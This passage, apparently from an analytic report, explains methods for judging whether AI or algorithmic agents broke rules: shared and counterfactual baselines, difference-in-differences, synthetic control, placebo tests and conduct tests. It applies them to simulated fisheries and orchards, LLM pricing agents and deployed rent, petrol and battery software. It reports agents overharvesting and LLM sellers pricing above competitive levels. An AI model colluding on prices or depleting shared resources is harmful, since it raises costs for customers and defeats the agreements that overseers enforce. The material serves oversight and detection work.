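Experiments on shared resources have mostly used a different kind of reference. In the 2024 study by Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues, agents pick apples in a simulated orchard where regrowth depends on how many apples remain on a tree, and a tree disappears once agents pick it bare. Some groups of agents were trained with reinforcement learning, and others used GPT-4. In nine scenarios, the researchers removed each apple with a probability of 30, 50 or 70 percent, once, twice or three times, always leaving at least one apple per tree. In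 three more, they added two bots that harvested greedily for a limited time.

They ran each scenario five times and compared the apples, the trees, how equally the harvest was shared and the agents' hunger with the same group's undisturbed runs. The reinforcement-learning groups generally scored higher after sudden losses, and the GPT-4 groups scored higher after the bots. A low score could mean that the shock did great damage, that the agents responded badly, or both. The paper says the undisturbed runs used as the reference do not necessarily show ideal behaviour.

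A similar shock to the lake shows how much this matters. Suppose the stock doubles each month, up to 100 tons, and the agreement allows a group to take half the fish. Disease then cuts a full lake to 60 tons before the harvest. A group that takes half leaves 30 tons, which grow to 60. A group that habitually takes 60 percent leaves 24, which grow to 48. Without the disease, the two groups would have had 100 and 80 tons. Their scores for the next month's stock depend on the reference:

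| Reference | Group taking half | Group taking 60 percent |
|---|---|---|
| The group's own undisturbed run | 60/100 = 0.60 | 48/80 = 0.60 |
| A shared undisturbed run | 60/100 = 0.60 | 48/100 = 0.48 |
| A compliant group after the same shock | 60/60 = 1.00 | 48/60 = 0.80 |

The two groups look equally good when each is compared with its own undisturbed runs, because overfishing lowers both the second group's reference and its result. A shared reference reveals the difference, but the compliant group still scores lower because of the disease. The observer has to run a compliant policy through the same shock to separate the effect of the disease from the effect of the group's behaviour. The disease then accounts for the fall from 100 to 60 tons, and overfishing for the fall from 60 to 48.

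*Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues, 2025) used a shared baseline to compare people with GPT-4 agents. The baseline was the median of the typical undisturbed results of four groups (people and GPT-4 agents, each with and without communication). All groups then faced the nine patterns of apple loss, along with a greedy bot that stayed throughout. The human groups scored higher than the GPT-4 groups. The GPT-4 agents did better when they could communicate, but even then their scores fell sharply when losses were both frequent and severe.

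People's scores stayed high as the losses grew worse, but every group faced the scenarios in order from mildest to harshest, so practice may have offset the extra difficulty. The researchers also ran a version with slower regrowth for 1,000 steps, four times as long. Only people took part, because the GPT-4 groups had exhausted the orchard within 250 steps even at the normal rate. About 60 percent of the trees survived. Without a calculated compliant harvest for the slower regrowth, it is unclear whether people took too much or the orchard could support no more.

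Other recent experiments calculate references that could answer this. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) compares language-model agents with self-interested users and with a planner that manages the resource for the whole group. If even the planner could not have sustained the resource, its exhaustion is not evidence of misconduct. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) uses the largest total harvest that would preserve the current pool, recalculated every round. This reference adjusts immediately after a sudden loss, but it adjusts in the same way after the agents have taken too much.

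An experimenter can also change a rule and leave the resource alone. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) sets up groups of ten agents that can punish one another for breaking a harvesting norm, and stops the punishment at step 15. The regrowth rate stays the same, so a given stock can still support the same harvest. If agents take more than that once the punishment stops, no change in the resource excuses it.

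### From simulated sellers to deployed ones

The demand experiment shows that a price cut in a boom does not prove competition, since one good counterexample from a laboratory is enough to discredit a general rule of evidence. It does not show how often real sellers behave this way, because the results change with details that vary between firms. When Grondin and colleagues gave two Q-learning sellers different exploration schedules, the one that explored for longer tended to exploit the other, and high profits for both became hard to reach. Results also differ between language models. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, GPT-4 sellers in an earlier study by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer charged more than the equilibrium price under each of two sets of instructions. With the same instructions, DeepSeek-V3.1 sellers did so on average under only one. Both models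 are much less capable than those that firms could use by late 2026.

The time sellers need also limits which results carry over to real markets. The Q-learning programs in the demand experiment took 2.3 million periods on average to settle, which is 266 years at one price an hour. At the same rate, Frick's sellers could reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 periods, or just under six years, and Keppo and colleagues' pairs of patient language models needed about 195 periods, or eight days. A firm could train the slower programs in a simulation before using them, but Eschenbaum and colleagues' results suggest that collusion learned this way may not last against real rivals.

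Some laboratory methods would work on a deployed agent if an investigator could obtain a copy. Fish and colleagues returned finished simulations to an earlier point, replaced a seller's written plans with text about avoiding a price war, and reran the simulations from there. Prices rose, which is evidence that such plans help cause high prices. An investigator could run the same test on a real seller using its software and records, along with copies or good models of its rivals' software.

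## Comparing the agent with other agents: difference-in-differences and synthetic control

An observer may lack the software to run a copy of an agent or the model to solve for an equilibrium, but may have records of other agents that went through the same change. If four compliant agents on the lake each cut their catch from 10 tons to 6.7 (rounded from 6.67 in earlier examples) when fish growth slowed, the observer can conclude that the fifth should have done the same, without knowing how fast the fish grow.

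Difference-in-differences puts this comparison into a formula:

estimated excess = (suspect's catch after − before) − (peers' average catch after − before)

If the suspect's catch fell from 10 tons before the change to 8 afterwards, while its peers' catch fell from 10 to 6.7, the difference-in-differences estimate is (8 − 10) − (6.7 − 10) = 1.3 tons. The change in the peers' catch measures the adaptation, which the other methods calculate from a model of the environment.

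Economists mostly use difference-in-differences to measure a policy's effect, so they compare people or firms that the policy affected with others that it did not. An observer judging an agent wants to subtract the effect of a change in conditions, so the agent's peers must be ones that the change also affected. The peers must also have complied, because their response is the standard for judging the agent.

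### Parallel trends and anticipation

The calculation is right only if the suspect's catch, had it complied, would have changed by the same amount as its peers' catch. Economists call this assumption parallel trends. It can fail even when every agent complies. Suppose the agreement allows the suspect 18 tons and its four peers 8 tons each. When growth falls, every share drops by a third, to 12 and 5.33 tons. If the suspect takes its 12 tons, it has cut its catch by 6 tons and each peer has cut its catch by 2.67, so the estimate is −3.33 tons and the suspect looks unusually restrained. If it takes 15.33 tons, the estimate is zero, and the observer misses an excess of 3.33 tons.

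Comparing percentage changes would solve the problem here, but it would create one if the agreement cut every agent's catch by the same number of tons, so the observer has to know enough about the agreement to choose the right scale.

Researchers usually check for parallel trends by looking at periods before the change. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) compares occupations with high and low exposure to language models. It estimates the gap between the two groups in each period, partly to see whether they were already diverging before the models became available.

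On the lake, this check would prove little. All five agents took 10 tons every month, so their trends were perfectly parallel, but the different policies that fit such a record diverge once growth slows. Parallel histories are better evidence when conditions varied before the change as well. (An observer can also allow for a limited departure from parallel trends instead of assuming none.)

Agents may also react before the change arrives. Suppose the suspect learns a month early that growth will fall and takes 12 tons while it can. If the observer uses that month as the "before" period, the estimate is (8 − 12) − (6.7 − 10) = −0.7, so overfishing before the change hides overfishing after it. *Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies* (Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller, 2010) suggests starting the "after" period at the first moment anyone could have reacted.

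### When the suspect affects its peers

Difference-in-differences also assumes that the suspect's conduct has no effect on its peers. Agents that fish the same lake will almost certainly violate this assumption. In each of the following cases, the suspect takes 8 tons and a compliant agent on a full lake would take 6.7:

| What the peers do | Peers' catch | Estimated excess |
|---|---|---|
| Comply, with the lake still full | 6.7 | 1.3 |
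| Comply, after the suspect has reduced the stock | 6.2 | 1.8 |
| Partly imitate the suspect | 7.5 | 0.5 |
| Match the suspect | 8 | 0 |

If the suspect took 8 tons every month, the stock would be down to 93 tons by the fourth month, and the peers would then take 6.2 tons, a fifth of what a lake with that stock can replace. The correct estimate is 1.8 if the reference policy starts from the lake as it is, and 1.3 if it starts from the lake as it would be under full compliance.

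Imitation is more damaging because the peers' overfishing makes the suspect look better. When all five agents take 8 tons, each exceeds the compliant catch by 1.3 tons, so the estimate is zero. Sellers that raise their prices together would pass the same test. To detect misconduct that a whole group shares, the observer needs peers from outside it.

### Synthetic control

Sometimes no peer resembles the suspect closely, but a mixture of several does. Synthetic control uses such a mixture as the baseline. If Y₁ₜ, …, Y_Jₜ are the catches of J peers in period t, the baseline is

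w₁Y₁ₜ + w₂Y₂ₜ + … + w_JY_Jₜ

where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1. The observer chooses the weights that bring the mixture as close as possible to the suspect before the change, for example by minimizing the sum of the squared gaps between them.

Suppose four agents fish different parts of a lake, and the agreement lets each take more when the water temperature suits its part. Agent A does best in warm water and B in cool water, while temperature makes no difference to C. A heatwave then warms the lake far beyond its usual range and reduces the total stock.

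| Agent | Warm month before | Cool month before | During the heatwave | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | 7 | 10 | 0.75 |
| B | 7 | 11 | 2 | 0.25 |
| C | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| Weighted mixture | 10 | 8 | 8 | |
| Suspect | 10 | 8 | 8 | |

Only these weights match the suspect in both earlier months. They give a baseline of 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 = 8 tons, so the suspect's excess is zero. Difference-in-differences with an equal average of the three peers gives an estimated excess of 2 tons, which would count as evidence against the suspect. The suspect's catch fell by 1 ton from its earlier average of 9, while the peers' average fell by 3, from 9.33 to 6.33.

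A simplified version of the model that Abadie and colleagues use explains the difference. A compliant agent's conduct in period t is

Yᵢₜ = δₜ + λₜμᵢ + εᵢₜ

Here δₜ affects all agents equally, μᵢ is agent i's sensitivity to some condition (warmth, in the example), λₜ is the strength of that condition, and εᵢₜ is random noise. Difference-in-differences assumes λₜ stays constant, so each agent's sensitivity cancels out when the observer subtracts "before" from "after". Synthetic control allows λₜ to change, provided the mixture has the same sensitivity as the suspect.

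The observer cannot see these sensitivities, but a mixture that tracks the suspect through many periods of varied conditions probably shares the suspect's. Abadie and colleagues show that the possible bias shrinks as the number of periods before the change grows. This example has only two months, so a good match could easily be luck.

Abadie and colleagues applied the method to Proposition 99, which California voters passed in 1988 to raise the cigarette tax by 25 cents a pack and fund anti-smoking campaigns. The average of the comparison states was a poor baseline because people there were already buying more cigarettes, with annual sales of 114 packs per person in 1988 compared with 90 in California. A mixture of Utah, Nevada, Montana, Colorado and Connecticut came much closer, at 92 packs, and also tracked California's sales over the preceding years. By 2000, annual sales in California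 were about 26 packs per person lower than in this synthetic California.

Spillovers were possible here too. Anti-smoking sentiment might have spread from California to the comparison states, which would make the measure's effect look smaller than it was. Smuggling cigarettes into California would make the effect look larger, because the sales figures come from tax records, which miss smuggled cigarettes. Abadie and colleagues thought neither problem was severe. They also left out 11 states that had introduced large tobacco programmes or tax increases of their own, just as an observer of the lake should leave out peers that were overfishing.

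Some agents are impossible to match. New Hampshire had the highest cigarette sales per person in every year before the measure, so no weighted average of other states could reproduce its figures. A regulator would have the same difficulty with a seller that always charges the highest price in a market. When the match is poor, Abadie and colleagues recommend against using synthetic control.

Synthetic control weights depend only on data from before the change, so the observer can fix and publish them before looking at what the agent did afterwards. This makes it harder to pick a comparison that supports a verdict the observer already favours.

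### Placebo tests

To find out whether chance could explain California's gap, Abadie and colleagues repeated the calculation for each of the 38 comparison states, as though that state had passed the measure. For each state, they divided the average squared gap after 1988 by the average squared gap before it, so that a state would not stand out just because its match was poor. California's ratio was about 130, the largest of the 39. If the measure had been assigned to a state at random, the probability of getting a ratio as large as California's would be 1/39, or 0.026.

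The lake has only five agents, so the lowest probability this test could produce is 1/5, however badly the suspect behaved. The observer would need at least 20 agents, including the suspect, to reach the conventional threshold of 0.05.

How the observer chose the suspect also matters. California was in the study because it had passed a law, not because its cigarette sales looked odd. Someone who monitors 39 agents and investigates the one with the largest gap can't report a probability of 1/39, because one of the 39 will always have the largest gap. They could instead use the ranking to decide which agent to investigate, then test it on later data.

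No published study appears to have used synthetic control to judge whether an AI agent complied with a rule, and the closest work uses it for other purposes. *Counterfactual Optimal Action Trees (COAT)* (2026) uses it, with placebo tests on other markets, to measure how an automated decision policy affected the markets that adopted it. *SYN-DIGITS* (2026) uses it to calibrate simulations of people. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) compares petitions by people who had access to an AI writing tool with a synthetic control. The petitions were longer and used a more varied vocabulary than the control, but a smaller share of them attracted comments or at least ten signatures.

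### Copies, updates and shared mistakes

Companies often run many copies of one AI model, but comparing an agent with its copies can miss errors because copies tend to make the same mistakes. If all the agents on the lake use a model that estimates growth at 1.6 when it is 1.5, each will take 7.5 tons, and comparing them will show no excess. The comparison hides any error that the agents share, whether it is an honest misjudgement or a tendency to overfish.

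Shared errors also reduce what the observer learns from extra peers. Suppose the conduct of each of n peers has random variation with variance σ², and the correlation between any two peers is ρ. Their average then has variance

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n

The average of 20 independent peers has a variance of 0.05σ², where σ² is the variance for a single peer. With a pairwise correlation of 0.8, the variance is 0.81σ², so averaging 20 copies is only slightly more precise than using one independent agent.

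This can happen even when agents are not exact copies. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (2025) finds that firms' pricing models can become correlated when firms choose certain model types or decide to share training data. *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (2026) finds that bids in electricity markets move together more when they come from the same algorithm provider than when they come from different providers.

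A shared mistake can reproduce a cartel's prices. Suppose both sellers in the earlier two-seller example run the same program, and the two copies test new prices at the same moments. Whenever one raises its price by 1, so does the other, and each loses one unit of sales instead of the two it would lose by raising its price alone. A program that ignores its rival will therefore estimate that customers are half as sensitive to its price as they are. With a unit cost of 1, it will settle at the joint-profit price of 5.5 instead of the competitive price of 4, even though neither program has rewarded or punished the other. Comparing the two programs would not reveal the mistake, because both make it.

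Updates cause a different problem, because a provider can change every copy at once. *Form Without Function* (2026) studies Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where every agent fetches the same instruction file every 30 minutes. The study compares behaviour before and after six changes to that file, but each change went to all the agents, so there is no unaffected group for comparison. If an update arrives in the same week as a change in the environment, the observer cannot separate their effects by comparing copies. Agents from another provider could serve as a comparison if both groups would have responded to the environmental change in the same way without the update. A provider could also release the update in stages and compare the updated agents with those still on the old version.

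The peers may also become inactive too soon to serve as a comparison. Of the 53,809 Moltbook agents that had posted or commented at least five times, 92.7 percent had stopped doing so at least two days before the end of a 40-day record. On such a platform, measurements of average behaviour before and after a change largely come from different agents.

### Isolating the peers or correcting for spillovers

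If an observer can run copies of a compliant agent, the simplest way to prevent imitation is to keep the copies away from the suspect. In the lake example, the copies would have a separate lake with the same slow growth, and would take 6.7 tons whatever the suspect did.

*SwarmSafe-Delta* (2026) uses isolation to measure how messages between language-model agents affect safety. It runs the agents to a certain point, freezes the result, and continues from there in three versions. The next agent receives either the real message from the agents before it, a neutral message in the same format, or no message. The difference between the real-message and no-message versions is the total effect of communication. The difference between the real-message and neutral-message versions shows how much of that effect comes from the content.

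Isolation takes a lot of resources because the observer needs many separate groups. Agents that interact within a group influence one another, so a large group may count as only one observation. *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (2026) compares two conditions with three runs of each. A test that treated every agent as independent gave a p-value of about 0.00000006, while an exact test that treated each run as one observation gave 0.10.

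With three runs per condition, the lowest p-value this test can give is 0.10. There are 20 ways to divide six runs into two groups of three. Here every run in one condition scored higher than every run in the other, but swapping the two groups would be equally extreme, so the p-value is 2/20. With four runs per condition, the lowest possible p-value would have been 2/70, or about 0.03.

Isolated peers may also face the wrong conditions for a comparison. The suspect has not depleted their lake, so their catches show what a compliant agent would take if every agent complied, not what it would take from the suspect's depleted lake. In a real market, the observer usually has no second copy of the market in which to isolate the peers.

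Another option is to correct the estimate for spillovers. Suppose the suspect's true excess is d tons, and each ton of it changes the average peer's catch by s tons. If the peers cut back, s is negative, and if they imitate the suspect, s is positive. Difference-in-differences then gives d − sd, so

true excess = estimated excess/(1 − s)

When the peers raise their catch from 6.7 to 7.5, s is 0.8/1.3, or about 0.62. Dividing the estimate of 0.5 by 0.38 recovers the true excess of 1.3. But the observer rarely knows s, and the corrected figure depends heavily on it. An estimate of 0.5 tons means an excess of 0.5 if s is zero and 2.5 if s is 0.8. If the peers match the suspect completely, s is 1 and no correction is possible.

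### Pricing software at German petrol stations

An observer can also compare whole groups, which stops effects between members of the same group from distorting the result. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) did this with local petrol markets in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. The study had detailed price records because German stations have to report every price change to the authorities in real time, but it had no data on which stations used the software.

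In *Identifying Algorithmic Pricing Technology Adoption in Retail Gasoline Markets*, Assad and colleagues (2022) inferred the adoption of algorithmic pricing from sudden changes in how each station set its prices. For each station and each measure of pricing behaviour, they tested every week as a possible break. They calculated an F-statistic for each week, which is high when separate patterns before and after that week fit the data much better than a single pattern. They took the week with the highest value as the most likely break.

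Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, summarize the version the journal accepted. That version uses four measures: how often a station changed its price each day, how quickly it responded to competitors, and how strongly it responded to oil prices and to local weather. A station counted as an adopter if the most likely breaks in at least two measures were within four weeks of each other. About 20 percent of stations met this test, and most breaks occurred in summer 2017.

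One of these measures could pick up a spillover. A station without the software may respond to competitors more often because a rival's software changes prices more often. In a July 2020 draft, Assad and colleagues thought this was not a serious problem, because in many two-station markets only one station showed signs of adoption.

Stations also chose whether to adopt the software, so adopters may have differed from other stations in ways that affected their margins, such as having better managers. To deal with this, the researchers used an instrument, a variable that influences adoption but should affect margins in no other way. Their instrument was the share of the brand's stations that had adopted, which they took as a sign that headquarters was encouraging the software.

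Suppose stations whose brands favoured the software were 50 percentage points more likely than other stations to adopt it, and their margins rose by 0.4 cents a litre more. If the brand's support affected margins only through adoption, adoption raised them by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 cents a litre. This reasoning fails if headquarters changed something else at the same time, such as its general pricing strategy. In a January 2021 draft, Assad and colleagues also tried local broadband quality as an instrument, since the software needs a fast connection, and found similar but somewhat larger effects.

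Higher margins alone would not show that competition had weakened, because software that predicts demand well could raise a station's margins without affecting its rivals. The researchers therefore looked at stations with no local competitor, where any increase in margins would reflect the software's own effect and not collusion. They found no significant increase. In markets with two stations, margins did not change when only one station adopted the software, but they rose substantially when both did. The published article reports the same pattern for markets with three stations.

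The size of the increase changed as the study developed:

| Version | Average increase in margins | Increase where every station adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Assad and colleagues, July 2020 draft | 12% | about 30% |
| Assad and co-authors, 2020 working paper | 9% | 28% |
| Assad and colleagues, January 2021 draft | 9% | 38% |
| Clark and Ershov, on the accepted version | about 15% | almost 40% |

The first three figures in the last column are for markets with two stations, and the fourth is for markets with two or three. The abstract of the 2024 article gives no percentages, and the older ones are still cited. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), for instance, quotes 28 and 9 percent. The percentages changed partly because the researchers divided by a different starting margin. Between July 2020 and January 2021, the estimated increase in two-station markets fell slightly, from 3.4 to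 3.2 cents a litre, but the percentage rose because the starting margin implied by these figures fell from about 11 cents to about 8.

Whether the stations' software had learned to collude is a separate question. The 2021 draft reports that margins started to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted, which would fit software that learns slowly. After adoption, stations also became more likely to respond immediately to a rival's price cut with their own, but no more likely to follow a price increase. One would expect a competing seller to follow both cuts and increases.

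However, the 2021 draft mentions that high algorithmic prices can result from correlated mistakes, as in the example of the two copies. Frick warns that discrepancies between this study and the simulations may weaken the evidence from both. The researchers say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any software company or petrol brand in the study.

The results may also depend on who chooses to adopt. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm* (2025), participants in a laboratory market could let an algorithm set their prices. Between 45 and 86 percent did so, depending on the treatment and the stage of the experiment, but the study found only limited evidence that this led to more collusion.

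Clark and Ershov note that nobody outside the industry knows which program each station uses. If two neighbouring stations run the same software, the provider may be coordinating their prices or passing information between them. If they run different programs, the programs would have had to learn by themselves to keep prices high. These possibilities call for different responses from regulators, so Clark and Ershov recommend that competition authorities take a census of the software in use.

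## Rental pricing software and grid batteries: studies of deployed algorithms

The study of German petrol stations found higher margins where every local station seemed to use pricing software, but it could not establish what the software was designed to maximize. Two later studies address that question with a conduct test, which compares how well different objectives explain the prices sellers charged. Both compare the seller's own profit with the combined profit of everyone using the same software. The first covers American apartments and the second covers large batteries in Australia. In each market, conditions changed in a way that should have changed prices even without collusion.

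### Apartment rents in a recession and a recovery

*Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026) followed rents in 50 American metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. By the end, the data covered 37,216 buildings with 7.2 million apartments. Many landlords used software that recommends a rent for each apartment, mostly RealPage's YieldStar or its rival, Lease Rent Options (LRO). Managers reportedly accepted 80 to 90 percent of the recommendations. Calder-Wang and Kim used conference surveys, press releases and social media to work out which management companies had adopted the software and when. By 2019, adopters ran a quarter of the buildings and a third of the apartments.

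Rental pricing software could help landlords notice shifts in demand sooner, which would be legitimate adaptation. It could also recommend the rents that maximize the combined profit of all its users. Calder-Wang and Kim call this coordination, but they use the word only to describe the prices and don't claim that anyone agreed to anything.

Suppose the competitive rent is $1,500 a month and then demand changes. Landlords without the software are slow to notice and keep charging $1,500. Suppose also that coordination, if there is any, adds $40.

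| | Competitive rent | Slow landlord | Adopter, competing | Adopter, coordinating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recession | 1,400 | 1,500 | 1,400 | 1,440 |
| Boom | 1,600 | 1,500 | 1,600 | 1,640 |

In a boom, adopters charge more than slow landlords whether or not they coordinate, so their higher rents are not evidence of coordination. In a recession, software that coordinated rents without speeding up adjustment would leave adopters' rents at or above those of other landlords, so adopters who charge less must be responding faster. Their lower rents don't rule out coordination, though, because the table shows that adopters who both coordinate and respond faster still charge $60 less than slow landlords.

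The slow landlords' rents are in effect a frozen reference, so an observer who used them as the baseline in a boom would count $100 of ordinary adaptation as suspicious.

Calder-Wang and Kim compared adopters with landlords who never adopted, using a form of difference-in-differences that allows for different adoption dates. Adopters' buildings were newer and more luxurious on average, so they compared buildings in the same metropolitan area and the same quarter of the rent range. In 2009, the software lowered adopters' rents by about 3.7 percent relative to non-adopters' rents. In 2015, it raised them by 2.7 percent and lowered occupancy by 0.7 percentage points. Adopters also cut rents more in cities where unemployment rose more.

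The evidence from the recession is weaker for occupancy than for rent. Landlords who cut rents sooner should have filled more apartments, but the estimated gain in 2009 was 0.4 percentage points, with a standard error just as large. The size of the rent cut is also uncertain. When Calder-Wang and Kim used each company's exposure to the software in other cities to predict adoption, the estimated cut grew to 16 percent, and the occupancy estimate turned slightly negative. Adopters' rents fell faster under both methods, and this result distinguishes the two explanations.

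### Neighbourhoods where more landlords adopt

A second comparison is between adopters in neighbourhoods where the software is more common and adopters in neighbourhoods where it is less common. In a boom, slow landlords charge too little and attract tenants who would otherwise rent from adopters. As more landlords adopt, fewer of these bargains remain, so adopters' rents and occupancy both rise. In a recession, slow landlords charge too much and lose tenants to adopters, so adopters' rents and occupancy both fall as slow landlords become rarer. If adopters coordinate, however, a larger group can raise rents further and accept more empty apartments.

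| As more landlords adopt | Adopters' rent | Adopters' occupancy |
|---|---|---|
| Faster response, recession | Falls | Falls |
| Faster response, boom | Rises | Rises |
| Coordination | Rises | Falls |

Calder-Wang and Kim found the third pattern. When YieldStar's share of a neighbourhood's apartments rose by 10 percentage points, its users' rents rose by 0.4 percent and their occupancy fell by 0.4 points. For LRO the figures were 0.7 percent and 0.56 points. Neither program's share had a significant effect on the rents or occupancy of the other's users. These results are for census tracts. Across zip-code areas, which are larger, the effects on YieldStar's users were smaller and no longer significant.

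Rising costs can produce this pattern, although faster responses alone can't. In the earlier two-seller example, higher costs raised the competitive price and reduced sales. If property taxes or wages rose most in the neighbourhoods where the software was spreading, landlords would have charged more and housed fewer tenants even if they were competing. Calder-Wang and Kim therefore do not treat this comparison as conclusive.

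### A conduct test for rents

Because landlords' costs are private, the conduct test starts from rents. Researchers calculate what costs would have to be under each objective, then check which set of costs is more believable.

1. Estimate how tenants choose between buildings, and so how many each building would lose by raising its rent.
2. Calculate the markup over cost that would maximize the landlord's own profit, and the markup that would maximize the combined profit of all users of the same software.
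3. Subtract each markup from the actual rent. This gives two estimates of the cost of housing one more tenant.
4. Remove the part of each cost that occupancy and the building's permanent features explain.
5. Check whether the remaining costs vary with the strength of local competition, which should affect markups but not costs.
6. Favour the objective whose implied costs vary less with competition.

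For step 1, Calder-Wang and Kim combined data on rents and occupancy in ten cities with census data on which households rent which kinds of apartment. They estimate that a building that raises its rent by 1 percent loses about 3 percent of its tenants. If every building in the data raised its rent by 1 percent, they would together lose only 1.3 percent, because tenants would have fewer cheaper apartments to move to.

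To illustrate the test, suppose two buildings each have 90 tenants and a true cost of $1,000, and each would lose one tenant for every $5 added to the rent. The most profitable markup for a landlord acting alone is 90/0.2 = $450. None of the tenants leaving the first building would move to another building with the same software, but one in ten of those leaving the second would. If the second building's software counts the profit on those tenants as its own, the effective loss falls to 0.18 tenants per dollar and the best markup rises to 90/0.18 = $500.

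| | First building | Second building |
|---|---|---|
| Observed rent | 1,450 | 1,500 |
| Own-profit markup | 450 | 450 |
| Joint-profit markup | 450 | 500 |
| Cost implied by own profit | 1,000 | 1,050 |
| Cost implied by joint profit | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Under the own-profit objective, we have to assume that the second building costs $50 more to run, and that this extra cost happens to occur exactly where coordination would have raised the rent. We don't need that coincidence under the joint-profit objective.

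The real test measures competition by how closely a building resembles its rivals in age, class and number of bedrooms. For each objective, it measures how strongly the leftover costs move with the predicted difference between the two markups. It then divides the gap between the two results by its standard error. A value above 1.96 favours joint profit at the 5% level.

Before RealPage bought LRO in December 2017, the test statistic was above 1.96 for the users of each program, and it remained above 1.96 when Calder-Wang and Kim accounted for buildings that shared a management company. They found no significant evidence that users of one program coordinated with users of the other (0.46). After the purchase, the test could not distinguish full coordination among all RealPage customers from competition (1.48), which is consistent with RealPage's statement that it kept running the two programs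 separately.

The result only ranks two objectives, and both could be wrong. Even if joint profit is the right description, that doesn't show that anyone programmed the software to pursue it. Calder-Wang and Kim list several other ways software could reach joint-profit prices, including by ignoring competitors or by underestimating how strongly tenants respond to rent. In the earlier example, two copies testing prices at the same moment reached the joint-profit price in this way.

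### Slow landlords, hidden costs and full buildings

Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that landlords without the software priced inefficiently, with markups 49 percent too high in 2009 to 2011, 21 percent too low in 2012 to 2015 and 29 percent too low in 2016 to 2019. This is an objection to using them as a competitive baseline, and so to comparing adopters with non-adopters. It doesn't affect the conduct test, which takes the non-adopters' rents as given, whether sensible or not, and estimates what an adopter's best response to them would have been.

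Correlated costs are a more serious problem. The test removes permanent differences between buildings, so an expensive location won't bias it, but a cost that changes over time along with local competition still could. For example, a wave of new luxury buildings gives existing ones closer rivals and may also push up the wages of maintenance staff. The test would then count part of the wage increase as evidence about markups. Calder-Wang and Kim have to assume that such links are unimportant, because they cannot test this with the rents.

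The economists Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol object that capacity is fixed. Suppose a building has 100 apartments, each costing $1,000 a month to run, and more than 100 households want to live there at any rent below $1,500. A landlord acting alone would charge $1,500, since a lower rent would only create a waiting list. An observer who assumed the landlord could always house one more tenant for $1,000 would count the whole $500 difference as a markup, although some of it reflects the shortage of apartments.

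Calder-Wang and Kim's model partly allows for this argument, although they do not address it by name. In the model, the cost of one more tenant rises steeply as a building fills up, so a landlord with few empty apartments has a high cost and a smaller implied markup. Halving the vacancy rate roughly quadruples the part of the cost that depends on occupancy. Full buildings alone also make it hard to explain why occupancy fell where the software was common. How well the model handles the problem depends on whether its cost curve has the right shape. Average occupancy in the ten cities was 94.8 percent, and since apartments stand empty for a while between tenants, a building with that average may have had little room to spare.

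### The $25 estimate and the RealPage lawsuits

For 2019, the joint-profit markup averaged $24.90 a month more than the own-profit markup, or 1.4 percent of the average rent of $1,798. Calder-Wang and Kim apply this difference to about 4.2 million American apartments whose landlords use the software, for a total of $105 million a month. That is about $1.25 billion a year, although the paper reports $1.5 billion.

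In slides for a Federal Trade Commission conference six days after the paper's date, Calder-Wang and Kim gave a headline figure of $53 a month. This matches the paper's estimate for full coordination among all customers of the merged company. The test could not establish that they coordinated fully, so the $25 figure is better supported.

Calder-Wang and Kim think $25 is probably too low, because landlords without the software would also have raised their rents in response. However, they compare the two markups at the rents landlords actually charged, which can overstate the effect. In the two-seller example, a cartel with a cost of 1 charges 5.5. At that price and sales volume, the own-profit markup is 2.25 lower than the joint-profit markup. Yet if the cartel ended, the price would fall by only 1.5, to 4, because each seller would sell more and its best markup would rise. Finding how far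 rents would fall requires solving for a new equilibrium. Calder-Wang and Kim don't attempt this because they have no model of how the slower landlords would behave in it.

Class actions against RealPage and landlords that used its software began in October 2022. According to the timeline in Calder-Wang and Kim's slides, the Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six large landlords in January 2025. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage would stop using competitors' non-public information when its software is running and would remove features that limit price decreases. By February 2026 the federal case was over, but lawsuits by state attorneys general and against other software providers continued. The settlement does not show which objective the software pursued, and Calder-Wang and Kim say their results are not forensic evidence of price-fixing.

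### Batteries that bid by software

*Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* tests for coordination in Australia's National Electricity Market, where software prepares the bids of large batteries. Its author, Nicolas Eschenbaum, also worked on the earlier experiments that tested frozen pricing programs against unfamiliar rivals. The data cover 52 batteries from April 2025 to February 2026. Eschenbaum linked 42 of them to 11 software providers. Tesla's Autobidder and Fluence's Mosaic controlled about two thirds of the capacity of those 42 batteries.

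The market operator holds an auction in each region every five minutes. A battery owner offers electricity at up to ten different prices, and the operator accepts the cheapest offers until supply meets demand. Everyone whose offer it accepts receives the price of the most expensive accepted offer. Batteries usually charge at midday, when solar power is plentiful, and sell in the evening.

Under a reform that took effect on 1 July 2025, the operator began publishing how much energy the batteries in each region held in total, updated every five minutes, and how much each battery had held the day before. Previously, bidders had to infer this from prices and past bids. When a region's batteries are nearly empty, evening prices will probably rise, so any owner who sees this in the data has reason to ask for a higher price. Batteries that use the same software will tend to raise their prices together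 because the software processes the same data in the same way.

Eschenbaum measured how closely the bids of pairs of batteries moved together within each day. Both columns show correlations, one for bid level (the average position of a battery's offers among its ten price bands) and one for timing (when the battery changed its bids).

| Pair | Bid level, before → after | Timing, before → after |
|---|---|---|
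| Same provider, same region | 0.369 → 0.371 | 0.216 → 0.354 |
| Same provider, different regions | 0.221 → 0.178 | 0.196 → 0.252 |
| Different providers, same region | 0.271 → 0.226 | 0.044 → 0.035 |
| Different providers, different regions | 0.217 → 0.180 | 0.050 → 0.035 |

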